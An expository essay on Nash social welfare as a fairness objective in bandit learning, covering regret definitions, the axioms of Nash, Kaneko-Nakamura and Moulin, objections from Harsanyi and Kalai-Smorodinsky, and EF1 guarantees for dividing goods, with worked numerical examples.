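# Nash social welfare as a fairness objective in online learning: axioms and regret bounds

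## What Nash social welfare measures, and what regret measures

Nash social welfare scores an outcome that affects N people by the geometric mean of their utilities, which is the Nth root of the product of those utilities. It is named after the mathematician John Nash, whose 1950 theory of bargaining favours the agreement with the highest product of gains. For a long time the measure was used mainly in economics and the study of fair division, where everyone's preferences are usually known in advance. Computer scientists have since made it an objective for online learning, in which an algorithm makes decisions over many rounds while still learning what those decisions are worth. Such an algorithm is usually judged by its regret, the amount it loses by not knowing the best choice from the start.

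*Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barman, Khan and colleagues, 2022) proposes the objective for clinical trials, where one patient receives treatment in each round. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (Ghosh, 2026) adds drug recommendation as an application. *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (Si Salem, Iosifidis and Neglia, 2022) applies the objective to shared computing resources, such as a network of caches that serve content requests together.

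### From many utilities to one number

A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one agent, meaning any person or party whose interests count. A welfare function, such as the sum or the minimum, combines all the agents' utilities into a single score, with higher scores for better outcomes. Most work on learning puts utilities between 0 and 1. Negative utilities cause trouble for Nash social welfare because it multiplies utilities, and two negative numbers have a positive product, so an outcome that is terrible for two people could get a high score.

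The Nash product is the plain product of the utilities, and the geometric mean is its Nth root. A third form adds up the logarithms of the utilities; engineers who divide network capacity know it as proportional fairness. On a fixed menu of options all three forms lead to the same choice. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and both the logarithm and the Nth root are increasing functions, so whichever option has the largest product also has the largest root and the largest sum of logs. (An agent with utility zero has no finite logarithm. The convention is to count it as minus infinity, which again puts the option last.)

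Take two agents and three options.

| Option | Utilities | Sum | Nash product | Geometric mean | Sum of logs | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0, 0.2 | **1.2** | 0.20 | 0.447 | −1.61 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.7, 0.4 | 1.1 | **0.28** | **0.529** | **−1.27** | 0.4 |
| c | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.2025 | 0.45 | −1.60 | **0.45** |

Option a has the highest sum, c has the highest minimum, and b scores highest on all three forms of Nash welfare. The product depends on proportional changes in utility, so it favors greater equality only up to a point. Moving from a to b lowers the first agent's utility by 30% but doubles the second agent's, so the product rises by a factor of 1.4. Moving from b to c lowers the first agent's utility by another 36% and raises the second's by only 12.5%, so the product falls.

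The sum, the geometric mean and the minimum are all related to p-mean welfare. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (Sarkar, Dutta and Ray Chowdhury, 2026) gives the general formula, which raises every utility to the power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks options as the sum does. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean. As p falls towards minus infinity, the p-mean approaches the minimum. In the example, b has the highest p-mean for every p from about 0.6 down to about −5.5, so choosing b does not require p to be exactly zero. However, the geometric mean is the member of the family that satisfies a particular list of axioms, including indifference to the units in which each agent's utility is measured.

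The three forms of Nash welfare rank outcomes identically but differ in the size of the gaps between them. If ten agents' utilities are all halved, the geometric mean also halves, while the Nash product shrinks by a factor of 1,024. Because regret measures a gap in welfare, choosing the product or the geometric mean changes how hard the learning problem is, even though it doesn't change which option is best in a fixed set.

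### Learning while deciding

The simplest model of learning by trial is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. In the setup given by *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), a learner has K possible actions, called arms, and T rounds. In each round, the learner pulls one arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn at random from that arm's distribution, which is fixed and unknown to the learner. In a medical trial, the arms are treatments, the rounds are patients, and the reward is how well the treatment worked.

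The learner therefore has to both explore, by trying arms to learn about them, and exploit, by using the arm that looks best so far. How hard this trade-off is depends on the feedback. A news site that shows one headline gets bandit feedback, since it learns whether the visitor clicked on that headline but nothing about the others. An investor who buys one stock has full information, because they can look up how all the other stocks did that day.

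Regret compares the learner with someone who knew the best arm from the start. Cumulative regret is T times the best arm's mean reward, minus the sum of the mean rewards of the arms the learner pulled. A crude method is to try every arm equally often and then commit to the one that looks best. Its cumulative regret is of order T^(2/3) when the length of the trial phase is well chosen. Better methods use the results so far to decide which arms to explore.

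The best-known of these uses an upper confidence bound, or UCB. For each arm, the learner adds a margin for uncertainty to the average reward so far. After n pulls of an arm, its margin is √(2 log T / n). With T = 10,000, the margin is 0.43 after 100 pulls and 0.06 after 5,000. The learner then pulls the arm with the highest total, which can be high because the arm's average reward is high or because the arm has been pulled few times.

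UCB's regret bound follows from the fact that, with probability at least 1 − 2/T², every arm's true mean stays within its margin throughout the run. In that case the best arm's bound is never below its true mean. The arm the learner pulls has a bound at least as high, and that bound exceeds the arm's own true mean by at most two margins. The loss in any round is therefore at most two margins of the arm pulled, so an arm that has been pulled many times cannot be much worse than the best. An arm pulled n times adds at most on the order of √(n log T) to the regret. The sum over K arms is largest when the pulls are spread evenly, which gives cumulative regret of order √(KT log T). Slivkins also proves that no algorithm can guarantee better than order √(KT) on every problem, so UCB is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

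Some papers report cumulative regret, and others divide it by T, the number of rounds, to get average regret. If cumulative regret is exactly √T, it rises from 100 after 10,000 rounds to 1,000 after a million, while average regret falls from 0.01 to 0.001. An algorithm is learning when its cumulative regret grows more slowly than T, because its average regret then shrinks towards zero. If cumulative regret is proportional to T, average regret stays constant above zero.

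Neither figure shows when the losses occurred or who bore them. A method that tries every option before committing to one concentrates its losses in the early rounds, so if each round treats one patient, the early patients bear them.

### Three places for the geometric mean

In a bandit with several agents, each pull gives every agent its own reward. One can take the geometric mean across agents in each round and add up the results, or add up each agent's utility over all rounds and take the geometric mean of the totals. When each round serves a different person, one can instead take the geometric mean across rounds.

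In *Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, Hossain, Micha and Shah (2020) score each round separately. Their motivating example has ten agents and two arms. Four agents get 1 from the first arm and 0 from the second, and the other six get 0 from the first and 1 from the second. Maximising the sum of utilities means always pulling the second arm, which leaves the four agents with nothing. Maximising the product doesn't help if the learner must choose a single arm, because either arm gives some agents 0 and so makes the product 0. The learner therefore chooses a lottery, which assigns a probability to each arm, and an agent's utility is its expected reward under that lottery. If the first arm has probability q, the Nash product is q⁴(1 − q)⁶, which is largest at q = 0.4, so the learner pulls the four agents' preferred arm 40% of the time.

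The score is positive only because the expectation comes before the product. Drawing the arm first and multiplying afterwards would give zero for every lottery. The score is therefore an ex ante measure, which describes each agent's prospects before the draw. Regret is defined with lotteries in place of arms, as T times the welfare of the best lottery minus the total welfare of the lotteries the learner used. Hossain and colleagues use the Nash product as the welfare measure in this formula, while Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024), in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*, use the geometric mean.

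Scoring each round separately can conflict with scoring the accumulated totals. Suppose two agents take turns receiving a good worth 1 to whoever gets it, for 100 rounds. In every round one agent has 1 and the other has 0, so the geometric mean is 0 and the sum over all rounds is 0. The sum is also 0 if one agent gets the good every time, though most people would call only turn-taking fair. The geometric mean of the agents' totals distinguishes the two cases. It is 50 with turn-taking, since each agent ends up with 50, and 0 when one agent gets everything.

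A fair coin toss in each round removes the conflict ex ante. Both agents then expect 0.5 per round, so the per-round scores add up to 50 over 100 rounds, and the geometric mean of the expected totals is also 50. More generally, if mean rewards do not change over time and the learner keeps to one lottery, each agent expects T times its per-round utility, so both measures equal T times the geometric mean for a single round. After the draws, however, one agent still gets nothing in each round, and over two rounds there is a 50% chance that one agent gets both goods. Over 100 rounds the luck mostly evens out, and the geometric mean of the actual totals averages about 49.75.

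Even with lotteries, the two measures can disagree when utilities change from round to round. Si Salem and colleagues call them slot-fairness, which adds up a score for each round, and horizon-fairness, which scores the agents' average utilities over time. In their example, a controller fixes a number x, here between 0 and 3. The two agents get 1 + x and 1 − x in odd rounds, and both get 1 + x in even rounds. Averaged over time, the first agent gets 1 + x and the second gets 1 whatever x is, so horizon-fairness is highest at x = 3. Slot-fairness with the sum of logs is highest at x = 0.5, since x must stay below 1 for the second agent to get anything in odd rounds. Total utility at x = 0.5 is half of what it is at x = 3. The three Nash forms also disagree in this example, because the best x for slot-fairness is about 0.71 with geometric means in place of logs, and 1 with products.

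This looks like a strong case for accumulating utilities over time, at least where the agents can wait. *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) does something close to this. In its example, a shop bakes one doughnut per step for one of five customers. Each step's score is the sum of the logs of the customers' doughnut counts so far, with one added to each count so that a customer with none does not make the score minus infinity. But counting old utilities in full has awkward effects too. In *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) imagine that Alice is alone for ten steps and Bob then joins. If Alice has received ten equal goods by then, choosing the highest product of totals at each step gives the next ten to Bob, although nobody wronged Bob by serving Alice when she was the only one there. Their remedy is to let old utilities fade from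 the totals.

When each person appears in only one round, like a patient who receives one treatment in a trial, no one accumulates rewards over time. Barman and colleagues therefore treat the T rounds as T agents and take the geometric mean of the T expected rewards. Nash regret is the best arm's mean reward minus this geometric mean. It is a per-round quantity and is never smaller than ordinary per-round regret, because a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same numbers.

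Suppose there are 100 patients and two drugs, one with mean benefit 0.8 and one with no benefit. One plan gives the useless drug to the first ten patients and the good drug to everyone else. Another tosses a fair coin to choose the drug for each of the first twenty patients, then gives the rest the good one. Both plans give ten patients the useless drug in expectation, so the average expected benefit is 0.72 and ordinary per-round regret is 0.08 in each. The geometric mean of the patients' expected benefits is zero under the fixed plan and about 0.70 under the coin tosses, so Nash regret is 0.8 under the first and 0.10 under the second. Nash regret differs only because the coin tosses spread the risk across twenty patients beforehand. About ten patients still receive the useless drug, which is why Ghosh argues for taking the geometric mean over the treatments that patients actually receive,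 and then the expectation.

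## The axioms that single out Nash social welfare

The case for the geometric mean over the sum, the minimum or some other p-mean rests mostly on axioms. An axiom here is a condition that a method of comparing outcomes should meet, and a list of axioms singles out a method when it is the only one that meets them all. The oldest such result concerns what two bargainers should agree to. Later results concern which outcomes are better for a whole group, which is closer to the purpose of a welfare function.

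### Nash's bargaining solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who can both gain by cooperating but have to agree on how. Each has a utility for every possible agreement and values a lottery over agreements at its expected utility. These utilities have no natural zero or unit, because adding a constant to all of a person's utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change that person's preferences. Nash assigns zero utility to the outcome without cooperation and leaves the unit arbitrary.

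Each agreement is then a point in the plane, with one person's utility on each axis. The available points form a convex set, since the bargainers can always use a lottery between two agreements. A solution is a rule that picks one point from every such set, and Nash wants it to meet four conditions. (Scale invariance is part of the set-up in the original paper, and later authors list it as an axiom.)

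- *Efficiency.* The rule never picks a point if another available point is better for both people.
- *Symmetry.* If swapping the two people's utilities leaves the set unchanged, both people get the same utility.
- *Scale invariance.* Changing the unit of one person's utility does not change which agreement the rule picks.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* If the rule picks a point from a large set, it picks the same point from any smaller set that still contains it.

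Only one rule meets all four axioms, and it maximises the product of the two utilities. To see why, suppose the units are chosen so that the available point with the highest product is (1, 1). Then no available point has utilities that sum to more than 2. If one did, a lottery giving a small chance of that point and otherwise (1, 1) would have a product above 1, because close to (1, 1) the product rises whenever the sum does. The set therefore lies on or below the line where the utilities sum to 2, and it fits inside a large symmetric square with one side on that line. In the square, (1, 1) is the only point that satisfies both symmetry and efficiency, so the rule must pick it. The original set lies within the square and contains (1, 1), so by independence the rule must pick (1, 1) there too.

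In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap belongings and have no money. The largest product of their gains is 60, with a gain of 12 for Bill and 5 for Jack. In that deal, Bill gives Jack a ball that is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, which in effect takes the place of a money payment. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a higher total but a product of only 56.

Nash's theorem falls short of a theory of fairness. Nash interprets symmetry as equal bargaining skill. The product counts only gains over the no-deal outcome, so a person who would be desperate without a deal gets no extra weight. The theorem also picks a single point from each set and does not rank the others.

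### From a bargain to a ranking

Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura filled both gaps in their 1979 paper *The Nash Social Welfare Function*. They measure each person's utility from a fixed state that is worse for everyone than any option under consideration, instead of from the no-deal outcome. Their theorem gives a ranking of all outcomes, including lotteries, for any number of people.

They assume that an outcome ranks higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, that the ranking ignores people's names, and that it has no sudden jumps. Their remaining axiom combines independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality, meaning that the labels of the options don't matter either. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) adapts the axioms to Markov decision processes. In its version of this last axiom, the ranking of two outcomes depends only on the ratio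 of each person's utility in one outcome to their utility in the other.

When all utilities are positive, the requirement that only ratios matter leads to ranking outcomes by their product. The outcomes (1, 2) and (2, 1) are equally good because they differ only in who gets what. Moving from the first to the second doubles agent 1's utility and halves agent 2's. Since only ratios matter, doubling one person's utility and halving another's must leave welfare unchanged from any starting point, and the same holds for any other factor. A series of such moves can give everyone the same utility. Each move keeps the product constant, so this common utility is the geometric mean of the original utilities. Of two equal outcomes, the one with the higher common utility is better for everyone, so an outcome with a higher geometric mean has higher welfare.

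So the ratio condition almost entirely determines the choice of Nash social welfare. It is a strong condition because it makes a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 count as much as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8.

### Two kinds of scale invariance

How much is left without the ratio condition? Moulin (2002), in *Cardinal Welfarism*, a textbook chapter, starts from weaker assumptions. The ranking must be symmetric between people, continuous, and monotonic, which means that raising one person's utility while the others stay put is an improvement. Moulin then adds independence of unconcerned agents: if somebody has the same utility under two options, that person's utility level should not affect which option ranks higher. For three or more agents, it follows that one can score an outcome by applying some increasing function g to each agent's utility and adding up the results. (With two agents the new axiom adds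 nothing to monotonicity, because if one agent is unconcerned only the other is left.)

The next axiom, common-scale invariance, narrows down g. Multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number, as when a currency switches from dollars to cents, must not change the ranking. A sum of this form satisfies the axiom only if, for every λ > 0, g(λz) = a(λ)g(z) + b(λ) with a(λ) > 0. The only increasing continuous functions with this property are positive powers, the logarithm, and negative powers with a minus sign in front, up to a positive factor and an added constant. They give the same rankings as the p-means with p above zero, at zero and below zero, respectively.

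Common-scale invariance excludes some natural-looking scores, including the doughnut shop's in the previous section, which added one to each customer's count before taking logs. That score ranks four doughnuts for one customer and none for another above one each, since 5 × 1 is more than 2 × 2. If the shop counts in tenths of a doughnut, the ranking reverses, since 41 × 1 is less than 11 × 11.

One more axiom, individual-scale invariance, narrows the p-means to the geometric mean. It requires the ranking to stay the same when one multiplies a single agent's utilities by a positive number and leaves everyone else's alone. Under a p-mean with p other than zero, multiplying agent 2's utilities by 10 multiplies that agent's term in the sum by 10 to the power p, which changes its weight relative to the others and can change the ranking. At p = 0 the score is a sum of logarithms, so the same change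 adds log 10 to the score of every option and the ranking stays the same. Individual-scale invariance is the ratio condition in another form, so together with symmetry and monotonicity it gives the product without the axiom about unconcerned agents.

Papers on learning often don't distinguish between the two scale axioms. Barman and colleagues cite Moulin for a list of axioms that Nash social welfare satisfies. The list includes "scale invariance" without specifying whether the scale is common or individual. If it is common, every p-mean with finite p up to 1 satisfies the whole list, so the list gives no reason to prefer p = 0. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) describes the p-means as the only class that satisfies several axioms, including "independence of scale". This is correct for a common scale but wrong for individual scales.

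Which axiom is appropriate depends on what the utilities measure. If a drug trial counts months of survival, all the patients share a unit, and it's hard to see why a ranking should stay the same when one patient is measured in months and another in weeks. The case for individual-scale invariance is much stronger when utilities express tastes, because nobody knows how to convert one person's enjoyment of jazz into another's enjoyment of the news.

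Barman and colleagues' list also includes the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle, which requires that welfare not fall when a policy moves utility from a better-off agent to a worse-off one, keeping their total the same and narrowing the gap between them. For example, a transfer that turns 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.6 and 0.4 leaves the sum at 1 and raises the product from 0.16 to 0.24. It lowers the sum of squares from 0.68 to 0.52, so the p-mean with p = 2 violates the principle. The principle holds when g is concave, meaning that each extra unit of utility adds no more to the score than the last one did. Among the p-means, this allows every p up to 1. A stricter version, which requires such transfers to raise welfare, also excludes the sum but still allows every finite p below 1.

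The transfer principle also fits awkwardly with individual-scale invariance. Applying it requires knowing who is worse off and whether a transfer preserves the total, and both depend on the units of utility. The product satisfies the principle in any units, but someone who adopts individual-scale invariance because utilities have no common unit can't also say that a particular transfer went from a better-off person to a worse-off one.

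### Rescaling and shifting the utilities

The options from the previous section illustrate these axioms. Their utilities were (1.0, 0.2) for a, (0.7, 0.4) for b and (0.45, 0.45) for c.

| Change to agent 2's utilities | Sum picks | Nash picks | Minimum picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | a | b | c |
| Multiply by 10 | c | b | a |
| Add 1 | a | a | a |

Multiplying agent 2's utilities by 10 multiplies all three products by 10, so b still has the largest product. The sum now depends mostly on agent 2's utilities, so it is largest under c, agent 2's favourite. Agent 1 now has the lower utility in every option, so the option with the highest minimum changes to a, agent 1's favourite.

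Adding 1 to agent 2's utility doesn't change the sum's choice, because every option's total rises by 1. The Nash choice, however, moves from b to a. Before the shift, going from a to b doubled agent 2's utility, but now it raises it only from 1.2 to 1.4, which isn't enough to make up for agent 1's 30% loss. Adding anything above about 0.27 has the same effect. According to Moulin, the sum is the only collective utility function that is independent of individual zeros, and the product is the only one that is independent of individual scales.

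The choice of zero point therefore matters morally, because it determines how badly off each person counts as being. Moulin illustrates this with a public facility on a street of length 1, where residents want the facility close to home. To use the product, one must first convert distances into positive utilities. One can give each resident 1 minus the distance, or set each resident's zero at the farthest the facility could be from that person's home. Suppose one resident lives at 0 and another at 0.5. With the same zero for both, maximizing the product puts the facility at 0.25. With separate zeros, it puts the facility at 0.5, the second resident's home, because that resident can never be more than 0.5 away and so gets zero utility at that distance. Under either method, the sum of utilities is the same at every location from 0 to 0.5.

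Kaneko and Nakamura's worst state is meant to set the zero point of utility, but someone still has to choose that state. Learning papers mostly use the lowest possible reward. In a drug trial, zero could mean immediate death or no improvement over the standard treatment. If zero means no improvement, the product gives far more priority to a patient whom the new drug barely helps than it would if zero meant death.

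### Objections and replies

Individual-scale invariance discards information about how much people care. In another of Moulin's examples, people in a shared room divide radio time among five stations, each person liking exactly one. The Nash solution gives each station time in proportion to its number of fans, just as it split the lottery 40 to 60 in the ten-agent bandit. If one fan enjoyed their station a hundred times as much as anyone else enjoys theirs, the schedule would stay the same, because the factor of a hundred adds the same constant to the sum of logs under every schedule.

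Moulin regards this as an advantage where utilities are matters of taste, since nobody can gain by exaggerating. Agents can gain by overstating their intensity under the sum, and by understating it under the minimum. Under the Nash product, they can still gain by misstating their zero point. If agent 2 in the table could persuade everyone that a utility of 0.35 is no better than nothing, option a would be excluded as unacceptable. The products for b and c would become 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 and 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.045, so agent 2 would get c, which they prefer to b.

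Moulin does not insist on the product when utilities measure something more serious than taste. If five boats are sinking and a rescuer can reach only one, Moulin thinks it should obviously be the one with the most people, whereas the Nash solution would be a lottery weighted by the number on board. If the radio stations carry news that people need from their home towns, Moulin finds equal time for each station more sensible. These judgments seem right, and they mean the axioms support the product only for certain kinds of utility.

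A different objection comes from an axiomatic argument for the sum. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumes that every individual and a social planner rank lotteries by expected utility, and that the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. In Mongin's (1994) form of the result, the planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant. The planner's value for a lottery can depend only on the individuals' expected utilities, because every individual is indifferent between lotteries that match on those. The planner also maximises expected utility, so it must value a fair coin toss between two outcomes at the average of their values, with the same rule for other odds, and only a weighted sum plus a constant satisfies this.

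A planner who maximises the product of expected utilities can strictly prefer a lottery to each of its outcomes. Suppose a fair coin toss decides between an arm worth (1, 0) and an arm worth (0, 1). The toss gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, so the product is 0.25, while each arm alone scores 0. Peitler, in a working paper on bargaining, argues that a rational chooser can't become strictly better off by randomising, and finds that Nash's solution is not rational in this sense.

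One can reply that the toss, unlike either arm, gives both agents a chance. A planner who values that chance has a reason to toss the coin, but no reason to toss it again after it lands, because both agents have then had their chance. This reply gives up expected utility for the planner while keeping it for individuals. I find no contradiction in that, but it is a real drawback.

Another reply is that the numbers Harsanyi's theorem adds up represent preferences over lotteries and need not measure well-being. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses this reply, which the philosopher John Broome calls "the standard objection". Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) trace a similar complaint to the economist Amartya Sen, who thought Harsanyi's theorems hardly relevant to social ethics. If each person's utility were the logarithm of their well-being, Harsanyi's sum would rank riskless outcomes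 by the product of well-being. This wouldn't justify the product of expected rewards that many bandit algorithms use, because Harsanyi's planner would take the logarithms before the expectation and so would give no credit for the coin toss.

Peitler's own axioms lead to relative utilitarianism, which rescales each agent's utility so that no deal is 0 and their best attainable outcome is 1, then adds the rescaled utilities. Changing the scale of any agent's original utilities doesn't affect this rule's choice either. With the no-deal outcome at zero, it picks b from the table, which scores 1.59, against 1.44 for a and 1.45 for c. But each agent's score depends on the best option for that agent, even if nobody would seriously propose it, so the rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

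Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, drop that axiom too and replace it with a form of monotonicity. If agent 1's best attainable utility stays the same, and agent 2 can now get at least as much as before for every utility agent 1 might get, then agent 2 should not end up with less. Nash's solution can break this rule. Suppose each agent can get at most 1, and Nash's solution is (0.75, 0.75). Then a new agreement worth (1, 0.7) becomes available, along with lotteries between it and agent 2's favourite, (0, 1). The new agreement raises the product of utilities from 0.56 to 0.70, so Nash's solution moves there and agent 2 loses 0.05, even though the change only widened agent 2's opportunities. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives both agents the same fraction of their best attainable utility, which here is about 0.77 each.

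Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution also has an awkward case. In Moulin's version, Ann and Bob share 10 grams of vitamin X and 10 grams of vitamin Y, from which their bodies make a compound they both need. Each gets one unit per gram from either vitamin, and both solutions give them 10 units each. Tests then show that Bob gets only half a unit per gram from Y. Nash's solution still gives them 10 units each, with all the X going to Bob and all the Y to Ann. Kalai and Smorodinsky's now gives Ann 11.4 and Bob 8.6, because the most Bob could get has fallen from 20 to 15. Bob loses out because some outcomes that would have been unfair to Ann are no longer possible. Moulin finds this unappealing for vitamins but plausible for goods such as restaurant meals, where utility is a matter of taste.

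The two solutions also fail to ensure that everyone benefits when there is more to share. In another of Moulin's examples, Jones and Smith mix two goods in different proportions, and with 12 units of each good they each get 8 units of utility. Doubling the supply of the good that Jones uses more heavily raises Jones's utility to 12 and lowers Smith's to 6 under both solutions.

The last difficulty is that multiplication gives a score of zero to every outcome in which someone has zero, so (0, 0, 0) ties with (0, 1, 1), and 0.001 for each of three people beats both. Monotonicity therefore fails when someone has zero, which is why the derivations above assume positive utilities. Mandal and Gan note that if every policy leaves somebody at zero, all policies tie for best. Adding a small constant to each utility breaks the ties but loses scale invariance, as with the doughnuts. Another option is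 to maximise the number of people with positive utility first, and then maximise the product of their utilities.

Lotteries remove the problem only when every agent gets something from at least one arm. An agent who gets zero from every arm is unconcerned in Moulin's sense, so it makes sense to leave them out of the comparison, but including them makes the product zero whatever the other agents get. If the utilities are known, one can drop such agents before multiplying. But a learner can't be sure from a finite number of zero rewards whether an agent's mean is zero or just very small.

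## What maximising Nash welfare guarantees when goods are divided

Someone who rejects the axioms might still accept Nash social welfare because of the outcomes it selects. The best evidence from outcomes concerns dividing goods among agents who care only about their own share. Maximising the product of their utilities protects each agent individually, although the objective is a single score for the whole group. The results below assume that all the goods are available at the start and that whoever divides them knows every agent's values.

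### Divisible goods

Suppose N agents share several goods, with one unit of each, and an agent can receive any fraction of a good. Good j is worth v_ij to agent i, a fraction of it is worth proportionally less, and the agent's utility u_i is the total value of what the agent receives. The Eisenberg-Gale programme, from a 1959 analysis of betting pools, picks the division that maximises the sum of log u_i. This is a concave maximisation problem, so a computer can solve it quickly.

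Giving agent i a little more of good j raises log u_i at the rate v_ij / u_i. At the maximum, every agent who holds some of good j must have the highest rate for it, since otherwise moving a little of it to an agent with a higher rate would raise the sum of the logs. If p_j denotes this highest rate, then v_ij / u_i ≤ p_j for every agent i and good j, with equality whenever agent i holds some of good j.

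These rates behave like prices. If agent i holds a fraction x_ij of good j and pays p_j per unit, the cost is p_j x_ij = v_ij x_ij / u_i. Summing over all goods gives u_i / u_i, so each agent spends exactly 1. A unit of money spent on good j buys utility v_ij / p_j, which is never more than u_i, so no other bundle costing 1 is better for agent i. This is a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, in which everyone has the same budget and buys the best bundle they can afford, and all the goods sell out. *Matching Markets* (Xu, Yang and Villa-Renteria, 2021) gives the proof in both directions, so every such equilibrium also solves the programme. The prices and utilities are unique.

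The division is envy-free because all agents have equal budgets, so each could have bought anyone else's bundle but chose one they like at least as much. It is also Pareto optimal, since a division that was better for one agent and worse for nobody would have a higher product of utilities.

The allocation that maximises Nash welfare is also proportional, meaning that each agent gets at least 1/N of the value they place on all the goods together. The first-order condition gives v_ij ≤ p_j u_i for every good j. Summing over the goods shows that agent i's value for all of them is at most u_i times the sum of the prices. The prices sum to N because N agents spend 1 each and buy everything, so u_i is at least 1/N of that value.

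For example, suppose agent 1 values some land at 8 and a water supply at 2, while agent 2 values them at 6 and 4. Giving agent 1 the land and agent 2 the water produces the highest total utility, 12. Agent 2 then has less than half of their total value of 10 and would rather have the land. The Nash solution also gives agent 2 one sixth of the land, for utilities of 6.67 and 5. The prices are 1.2 for the land and 0.8 for the water.

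The same condition limits the gains from switching to any other division. At these prices, an agent's utility from a new bundle, divided by their current utility, is at most the cost of the new bundle. All the bundles together cost at most N, so these ratios average at most 1. The percentage gains from switching therefore never add up to more than the percentage losses, a property engineers call "proportional fairness". In the example, switching to the division with the highest total utility raises agent 1's utility by 20% and lowers agent 2's by 20%.

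Agents with unequal claims can have unequal budgets, which weight the logarithms of their utilities in the objective. *Infinite-Dimensional Fisher Markets and Tractable Fair Division* (2020) shows that an agent with a given fraction of the total budget then gets at least that fraction of their value for all the goods, even when there are infinitely many goods.

### Indivisible goods

If two people both want one painting, the one who doesn't get it will envy the other. Setting a price doesn't solve this. If each has a budget of 1, both can afford the painting at any price up to 1, and neither can afford it at a higher price. A weaker standard is envy-freeness up to one good (EF1), which requires that no agent prefers another's bundle once some single good is removed from that bundle.

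EF1 is easy to achieve without Pareto optimality. If agents take turns picking their favourite remaining good, each agent likes each of their picks at least as much as anything picked later. An agent can therefore envy a rival only because of a good the rival picked before the agent's first turn, and each rival has at most one such good. But the agents might all gain by trading goods afterwards, so the allocation may not be Pareto optimal.

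In *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019) prove that maximising the product of people's values over allocations of whole goods always achieves both envy-freeness up to one good (EF1) and Pareto optimality, provided that values are additive, so that a bundle is worth the sum of the values of its goods. Maximising the sum or the minimum of people's values instead can violate EF1, and maximising either of them among EF1 allocations can violate Pareto optimality. They also give an example in which every way of rounding the divisible solution to whole goods violates EF1.

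Pareto optimality holds for the same reason as before. For EF1, suppose agent 1 envies agent 2 no matter which one good is removed from agent 2's bundle. Among the goods in that bundle that agent 1 values, give agent 1 the one with the lowest ratio of agent 2's value to agent 1's value. Let a be agent 1's utility before the move, b agent 1's value for this good, and B agent 1's value for agent 2's whole bundle.

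The lowest ratio for a single good can't exceed the ratio for the whole bundle, so agent 2 loses at most a fraction b/B of their utility. Agent 1 would still envy agent 2 without this good, so B − b is more than a, which means B is more than a + b. Agent 2 therefore keeps more than a/(a + b) of their utility, while agent 1's utility grows by a factor of (a + b)/a. Because a/(a + b) and (a + b)/a multiply to 1, the product of utilities rises. So an allocation with that much envy can't have the highest product.

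Here is a small inheritance.

| Good | Value to agent 1 | Value to agent 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Piano | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Desk | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Clock | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose agent 1 has the lamp and agent 2 has everything else. The total utility is 12, the highest possible, and the product is 2 × 10 = 20. Agent 1 values the lamp at 2 and agent 2's goods at 8, or 4 without the piano, so the allocation violates EF1. Of agent 2's goods, the desk has the lowest ratio of agent 2's value to agent 1's. Moving it to agent 1 gives utilities of 5 and 7 and a product of 35, which is the maximum. Moving the clock instead, the good agent 2 values least, raises the product only to 24.

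When every allocation leaves some agent with zero utility, as with three agents and two goods, the theorem needs the two-step rule mentioned earlier. Caragiannis and colleagues first find a largest possible group of agents who can all have positive utility, then maximise the product of utilities within it. Nobody outside the group can envy a member by more than one good. An outsider who did would value at least two goods in the member's bundle. One of these could be given to the outsider while leaving the member with positive utility, so a larger group would have been possible. The rule doesn't determine which agents to leave out when several groups tie for largest.

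Avoiding zeros can also leave most agents with much less utility. *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules* (Celine, Suksompong and Yuen, 2024) describes a family of cases, including one with ten agents and ten goods. Only one allocation gives everybody something, and it gives one agent a utility of 10 and the other nine 1 each. Another allocation has a product of zero because it lowers one agent's utility from 1 to 0, but it raises eight others from 1 to 9 or 10. Both are EF1 and Pareto optimal, and most people would probably prefer the second.

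Another fairness standard is the maximin share, the most an agent can guarantee itself by dividing the goods into N bundles and receiving the one it values least. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the Nash rule gives each agent at least 2/(1 + √(4N − 3)) of this share and that no better bound is possible. The fraction is one half for three agents and shrinks towards zero as N grows.

The guarantees also depend on values being additive. When a good adds less value the more an agent already has, the allocation with the highest product of values can violate EF1. It still satisfies a weaker version based on how much value the other bundle would add to the agent's own. When goods are worth more together than apart, like a left and a right shoe, sometimes no allocation is both EF1 and Pareto optimal.

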